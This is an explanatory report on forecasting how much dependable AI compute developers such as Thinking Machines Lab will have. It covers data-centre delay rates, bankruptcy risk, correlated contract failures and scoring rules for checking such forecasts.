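When a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, its lenders usually want the chips to keep earning money, so they have a reason to keep the site running or sell it to someone who will. A developer might even pay less for computing power afterwards.

Colossus 2 cost about $32,500 per H100e, or $0.74 an hour over five years. If a buyer acquired a similar site from a bankrupt owner at half that cost, it could charge $0.37 an hour less and earn the same return on its money. That saving is about a quarter of the usual $1.50 price. The buyer would have little reason to pass it on while compute was scarce, but a wave of bankruptcies would be more likely when compute was plentiful.

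New users have already taken over capacity at sites that were in demand. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia site in March 2026 but withdrew during the summer. Google also turned the capacity down, but Anthropic took it in August. Similarly, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead of using it to train its own models. Neither owner was bankrupt, so these cases are better evidence that owners can find new users for their capacity than that the capacity can pass smoothly through a bankruptcy.

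The argument is much weaker for unfinished sites. Nearly all of Nscale's contract value and all of SB Energy's data-centre backlog depend on capacity that wasn't running in September. A buyer of a half-built site would still need money for chips and construction, possibly when lenders were least willing to provide it. If the site had no electricity, the buyer would have to wait for that too.

If a supplier goes bankrupt, a developer may lose access to its chips even at a working site. American bankruptcy law allows a company to reject contracts it no longer wants, subject to court approval. A bankrupt supplier with a low-priced contract could try to end it and rent the chips to someone else. The developer could then lose access for two months in the middle of a 90-day training run.

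Whether a developer keeps access to compute after its supplier fails also depends on why the supplier failed. If the supplier borrowed too much but its customers were still financially healthy, a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could rent the site from the next owner. If the supplier failed because the developer that was its main customer stopped paying, that developer couldn't afford the compute even at a lower price, and the chips would probably go to a competitor.

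## How can the evidence be turned into a forecast?

An analyst can forecast a developer's dependable compute in six steps:

1. Choose the amount of compute and the date.
2. List the developer's capacity by supplier, starting from what is running now.
3. Convert dollars and gigawatts to H100e.
4. Give each contract a probability of arriving on time.
5. Subtract the compute that will serve customers.
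6. Simulate the total many times, including events that could delay several contracts at once.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how the developer divides its compute. A training run on 500,000 H100e needs about 413 MW of IT power with Blackwell chips. A developer that uses half of its compute to serve customers would need a fleet of at least 826 MW. With 1 GW, it could do the run, keep serving customers with half of its compute, and have about 105,000 H100e left for experiments.

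Other splits give very different thresholds. AI 2027 projects that a leading developer in late 2027 will use only 20% of its compute for training runs, with another 20% for serving customers, 20% for generating synthetic training data and 35% for experiments. On that split, the same run would require a fleet of 2.5 million H100e, or slightly more than 2 GW.

If the forecast is about the frontier, the threshold also has to rise with the date. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2028 would use 25 times as much compute as that of mid-2026.

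For the second and third steps, the analyst records each contract's amount, start date, end date and exit terms. Prices and chip efficiency are uncertain, so the simulation should use ranges for them.

### How often do data centres open on time?

Published delay rates vary widely because they cover different sets of projects. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that 26% of the 110 large data centres due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). Sightline Climate (2026) expected that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 would not be ready by the end of that year.

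SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that nearly 600 projects with more than 30 GW were originally supposed to open in 2026, but by April only about 200 projects with 10 GW were still likely to. SynMax has also estimated that 40% of sites might be late, which the companies deny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

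Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that the high figures mostly reflect speculative projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which in six months had changed its forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5%. This stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, and SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending it because it sells it.

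Their criticism of the samples is convincing, though, because announcing a data centre takes little commitment. Of 583 projects announced in 2025, 90% had not reached construction, according to GlobalData figures in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. GlobalData rated only 6% of those as highly likely to start construction.

An analyst should therefore choose an on-time rate that fits the project's stage. SemiAnalysis considers a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. For such a project, Sightline Climate's 2025 on-time rate of 74% is a reasonable starting point. The rate should be higher for an experienced builder, since Sightline Climate found that newer and smaller companies had the most delays. For a project that has only been announced, SynMax's figures suggest a rate of about one in three.

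Many late projects still deliver part of their capacity. The builder of a New Jersey campus for the neocloud Nebius planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that about 25 MW was running in mid-December. A simulation can include such cases if it draws a delivery date for each block of capacity instead of treating each contract as all or nothing.

### One large contract or four small ones

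Treating contracts as all-or-nothing still helps show how shared risks affect a forecast. Suppose Developer A has one contract for 2 GW and Developer B has four for 0.5 GW each. If each contract has an 80% chance of being delivered on time, both developers can expect 1.6 GW on average.

A has an 80% chance of getting at least 1 GW. B gets that much if two or more of its contracts arrive. If the contracts are independent, the chance is:

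1 − 0.2⁴ − (4 × 0.8 × 0.2³) ≈ 97%

If one event would stop all four contracts, B's chance is also 80%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a lending freeze that stops every contract, each contract must have an 89% chance of being fulfilled when there is no freeze to keep its overall chance at 80%. B's chance of getting 1 GW is then 90%.

| Capacity needed | A: one contract | B: independent contracts | B: 10% chance of a shared shock | B: contracts all fail together |
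|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW | 80% | Over 99% | 90% | 80% |
| 1 GW | 80% | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| 1.5 GW | 80% | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| 2 GW | 80% | 41% | 56% | 80% |

Having several contracts helps B reach a low threshold but hurts it at 2 GW, where it needs the capacity from all four. The assumed split of compute can therefore change which developer looks stronger. If half of the compute serves customers, 1 GW is enough for the 500,000-H100e run, and B is at least as likely as A to manage it. If training gets only 20%, as AI 2027 expects, a run on 484,000 H100e takes the full 2 GW, and A is at least as likely as B to manage it.

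The shock also means that B's chance of reaching any threshold can't exceed 90%, however many contracts it signs, because there is a 10% chance that everything fails.

A real forecast has too many uncertain inputs for a formula like this, so the analyst needs a simulation. In each trial, the program first draws whether each shared event happens, such as a lending freeze or a delay to Nvidia's Rubin chips. It then draws a delivery date for each contract, with later dates for contracts that those events affect. Finally, it draws the chip efficiency and the share of compute that serves customers, and calculates how much compute is left for training. The forecast is the proportion of trials in which that amount passes the threshold.

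Errors in the inputs can also be correlated. Epoch AI samples Anthropic's cloud spending for 2024 and 2025 with a correlation of 0.5, presumably because a misunderstanding about what one year's figure includes would probably affect the other year's.

Nobody knows how likely a shared shock is, so the analyst should try several probabilities. In the example, B's chance of getting 1 GW is 94% if the probability of the shock is 5%, 90% if it is 10% and 80% if it is 20%.

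### Counting an investment and its contract once

Suppose an analyst gives a developer a 50% chance of getting enough compute, then learns that it has a firm contract. If such contracts are four times as common among developers that get enough compute as among those that don't, the chance rises to 80%.

The analyst then learns that the supplier also owns part of the developer. Stakes and contracts often come together, so the correct comparison is only among developers that already have a contract. If 90% of those that get enough compute also have a stake, compared with 85% of those that don't get enough, the chance rises only from 80% to 81%. Among all developers, stakes might be twice as common for those that get enough compute, but multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by two would give 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too high because it ignores the overlap between stakes and contracts.

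In a simulation, the analyst should enter the capacity once, under the contract, and let the investment affect only the developer's ability to pay.

When Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026, SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI hasn't published its existing capacity, so a forecaster can't convert the tenfold increase into a number of chips.

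The investment was $5 billion and came with priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. Anthropic's contract with Nscale implies a price of about $16 billion a year for each gigawatt of these systems. At that price, $5 billion would rent about 0.3 GW for a year. Adding the promised increase to that 0.3 GW would probably count the same chips twice.

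### Thinking Machines Lab's gigawatt

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company's compute is difficult to forecast because its largest deal has few published terms. In March 2026, it announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy "at least one gigawatt" of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). It also said that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" in the company. Nvidia had already invested in 2025 and gave no terms for the new deal, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

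The other known deals are much smaller:

| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Published size | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nvidia | At least 1 GW | At least 1 GW, from early 2027 |
| April | Google Cloud | "Single-digit billions" of dollars | 50–200 MW |
| May | Unnamed | $471.7 million for 5,000 Nvidia B300 chips | 10 MW |
| September | Crusoe | $65 million a year | 4 MW, for inference |

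Google Cloud (2026) announced the April deal without giving a price or a number of chips. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) takes the dollar figure from TechCrunch, which attributes it to an unnamed source. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote AI 2027's timelines, converted that figure to 50–200 MW. The conversion looks reasonable, since $1 billion to $9 billion spread over three years would rent about 20 to 190 MW of Blackwells at $1.50 per H100e-hour.

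Thinking Machines Lab's deal with the cloud company Crusoe is for running finished models, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). It therefore shouldn't count towards training capacity.

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't appear to have enough money for the gigawatt announced in March. It raised $2 billion in 2025 and was in talks in September 2026 to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). By late November, nobody had reported that the round had closed. At Nscale's price, the entire round would rent 1 GW for about four months. If the company spent Nvidia's half on Vera Rubin systems, that money would help pay for the announced gigawatt rather than add capacity to it.

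### What moved FutureSearch's estimate

FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines Lab will have 0.7 GW of dedicated AI compute at the end of 2028. That would put it almost four years behind OpenAI, which had 0.6 GW at the end of 2024.

A fuller version of the forecast, with a median of 0.74 GW, gives these probabilities:

| Capacity at the end of 2028 | Chance of having at least this much |
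|---|---|
| 0.18 GW | 90% |
| 0.39 GW | 75% |
| 0.74 GW | 50% |
| 1.15 GW | 25% |
| 1.83 GW | 10% |

The chance of having at least 1 GW from all suppliers is therefore about one in three, even though the Nvidia partnership alone is for at least that much. FutureSearch lowers its estimate mainly because installation would start in 2027 and probably continue into 2029. It also notes that a 1 GW data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, far more than the company has raised. Nobody has publicly identified a site, a hosting partner or a power contract for the Vera Rubin systems.

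Google Cloud and other rented capacity raise the estimate by about 0.1 to 0.2 GW. That leaves roughly 0.54 to 0.64 GW from the Nvidia partnership, or a little over half of the announced gigawatt. A comparison with similar companies also changed the forecast slightly. FutureSearch doesn't give a number for how much each reason mattered.

Thinking Machines Lab could avoid the construction cost by renting a data centre that someone else pays to build, but renting 0.7 GW at Nscale's price would cost about $11 billion a year. FutureSearch's own median forecast is that the company will have raised only $8.8 billion in total by the end of 2028. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* puts the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 at $460 million, about 4% of that rent.

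These forecasts are compatible if most of the chips arrive late in 2028, so that the company has paid only a few months' rent by then, or if Nvidia guarantees the rent. Otherwise, 0.7 GW looks too high.

Even with 0.7 GW, Thinking Machines Lab might not be able to use 500,000 H100e for training. FutureSearch estimates elsewhere that a GB300 needs about 3.1 kW including cooling. If each GB300 counts as 2.53 H100e, like a GB200, the run needs about 0.61 GW. The probabilities in the table imply a chance of about 57% that the company will have that much in total. If half of its compute served customers, it would need twice as much power, and its chance of having that is only about 23%. Rubin chips should be more efficient, so the real chances are probably somewhat higher.

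### The other small developers

FutureSearch made the same forecast for five other developers. Three of them are new: Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver; Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean co-founded in August 2026 with Google as a founding investor; and AMI Labs, led by Yann LeCun. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Developer | Median for the end of 2028 | Range | Main known source of compute |
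|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0.9 GW | 0.15–1.8 GW | Nvidia partnership |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | 0.06–1.09 GW | Google's TPUs and priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | 0.01–1.15 GW | Google, with no published amount |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | 0.025–0.75 GW | Nvidia chips on Google Cloud |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | 0.01–0.6 GW | Rental from SpaceX |
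| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | 0.003–0.21 GW | None published |

The comparison gives Thinking Machines Lab a median of 0.9 GW, while FutureSearch's other pages give 0.74 and 0.7 GW. These differences are small compared with the range, but they show that the second digit of the medians means little.

The forecast for Discovery Loop seems to depend heavily on Google's investment in the company. Its median is higher than Reflection AI's, even though Discovery Loop has published no capacity figures and Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips that are already running. Either side can end that rental on 90 days' notice, which is a good reason to be cautious about Reflection AI. But a higher median for Discovery Loop makes sense only if Google's investment reliably predicts future compute.

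### Comparing past announcements with delivered capacity

The most direct way to test forecasts like these is to check a complete list of old announcements against how much capacity was running on the promised dates. The analyst has to define capacity before looking at the results, because small changes to the definition can change the outcome.

When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres in November 2025, it predicted when in 2026 each of five campuses would pass 1 GW of total facility power, which includes cooling. Its later data put the IT power of the New Carlisle campus at 910 MW in March 2026 and that of Colossus 2 at 946 MW in June. If cooling and other overheads added 10%, their total power was about 1,001 and 1,041 MW, so both had passed 1 GW.

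FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI has a similar problem. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to have about 2.2 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027, mostly at Abilene, but OpenAI had already reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. The forecast probably covers only the Stargate sites, while OpenAI's figure includes capacity rented from Microsoft and others, so comparing the two would greatly understate OpenAI's growth.

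The delivered capacity is often an estimate as well. When a satellite image shows a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes the building will start operating 150 days later, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. A forecast that uses the same assumption will tend to match Epoch AI's dates even if the assumption is wrong, so company disclosures or electricity records are a better check.

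A list of famous projects would also be misleading. The first two buildings at Abilene were operating 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project measured in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. As the title indicates, Stargate as a whole hasn't kept up that pace, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

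The largest published check of this kind is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which covers 168 projects with 11 GW of capacity. SynMax compared its satellite observations with the dates the sites reportedly came online. The check is useful for the fourth step of the procedure, but SynMax was testing a product it sells, and the check doesn't cover which developer got the chips.

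SemiAnalysis forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. When it cited this forecast as a success in June, the forecast had matched CoreWeave's own guidance but could not yet be checked against the actual year-end figure.

### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns the comparison into a number. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the capacity arrives on time and 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% of such forecasts come true, the average score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

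FutureSearch forecasts amounts, which need a different rule. One option is the pinball loss, which scores a forecast q of a given percentile τ, written as a fraction, against the actual amount y:

Loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is less than q

If Thinking Machines Lab has 0.4 GW at the end of 2028, FutureSearch's median of 0.74 GW scores 0.5 × 0.34, or 0.17. Using the announced 1 GW as the median would give a worse score of 0.30. FutureSearch's median does better than the announced figure if the company ends up with less than 0.87 GW. A full evaluation would average the scores for all the published percentiles, which penalises ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

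Distinguishing a forecaster's skill from luck takes many forecasts. If contracts rated at 80% arrive on time only 70% of the time, an analyst would need about 60 such contracts to have an even chance of detecting the error at the usual 95% confidence level. If one lending freeze could delay many of the contracts at once, the analyst would need more, preferably from several years.

FutureSearch has promised to grade its forecasts of Thinking Machines Lab's revenue, valuation and model ranking, but none has come due yet. Its compute forecasts can't be graded until the end of 2028.

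### Do investor ties improve the forecast?

No known published study has tested whether investor ties improve compute forecasts after accounting for contracts and revenue. Existing checks cover only construction dates.

A researcher with delivery records could test whether investor ties improve the forecast. The first step would be to list every compute contract due in, say, 2024 and 2025, including small contracts and those that failed. Two models would then predict on-time delivery using only information available when the companies signed each contract. The first would use the contract's terms, the supplier's record, and the developer's revenue and cash. The second would also use whether the supplier owned part of the developer. The researcher would then forecast 2026 deliveries with both models and compare their Brier scores. If the second model scored no better, the investor ties would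 have added nothing useful.

The main difficulty is that the same few companies account for most of the large contracts. A pattern specific to one pair, such as Amazon delivering to Anthropic on time, could therefore look like a general effect of investment. To guard against this, the researcher could leave out one developer at a time, fit both models to the others, and see how well each model predicts the one left out.

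Until someone runs such a test, an analyst can publish forecasts with and without a bonus for investor ties. In the earlier example, raising each contract's chance from 80% to 85% raises A's chance of reaching 1 GW by five percentage points, and B's by less than two if B's contracts are independent. The bonus therefore matters most for a developer that relies on one large contract, such as Thinking Machines Lab.
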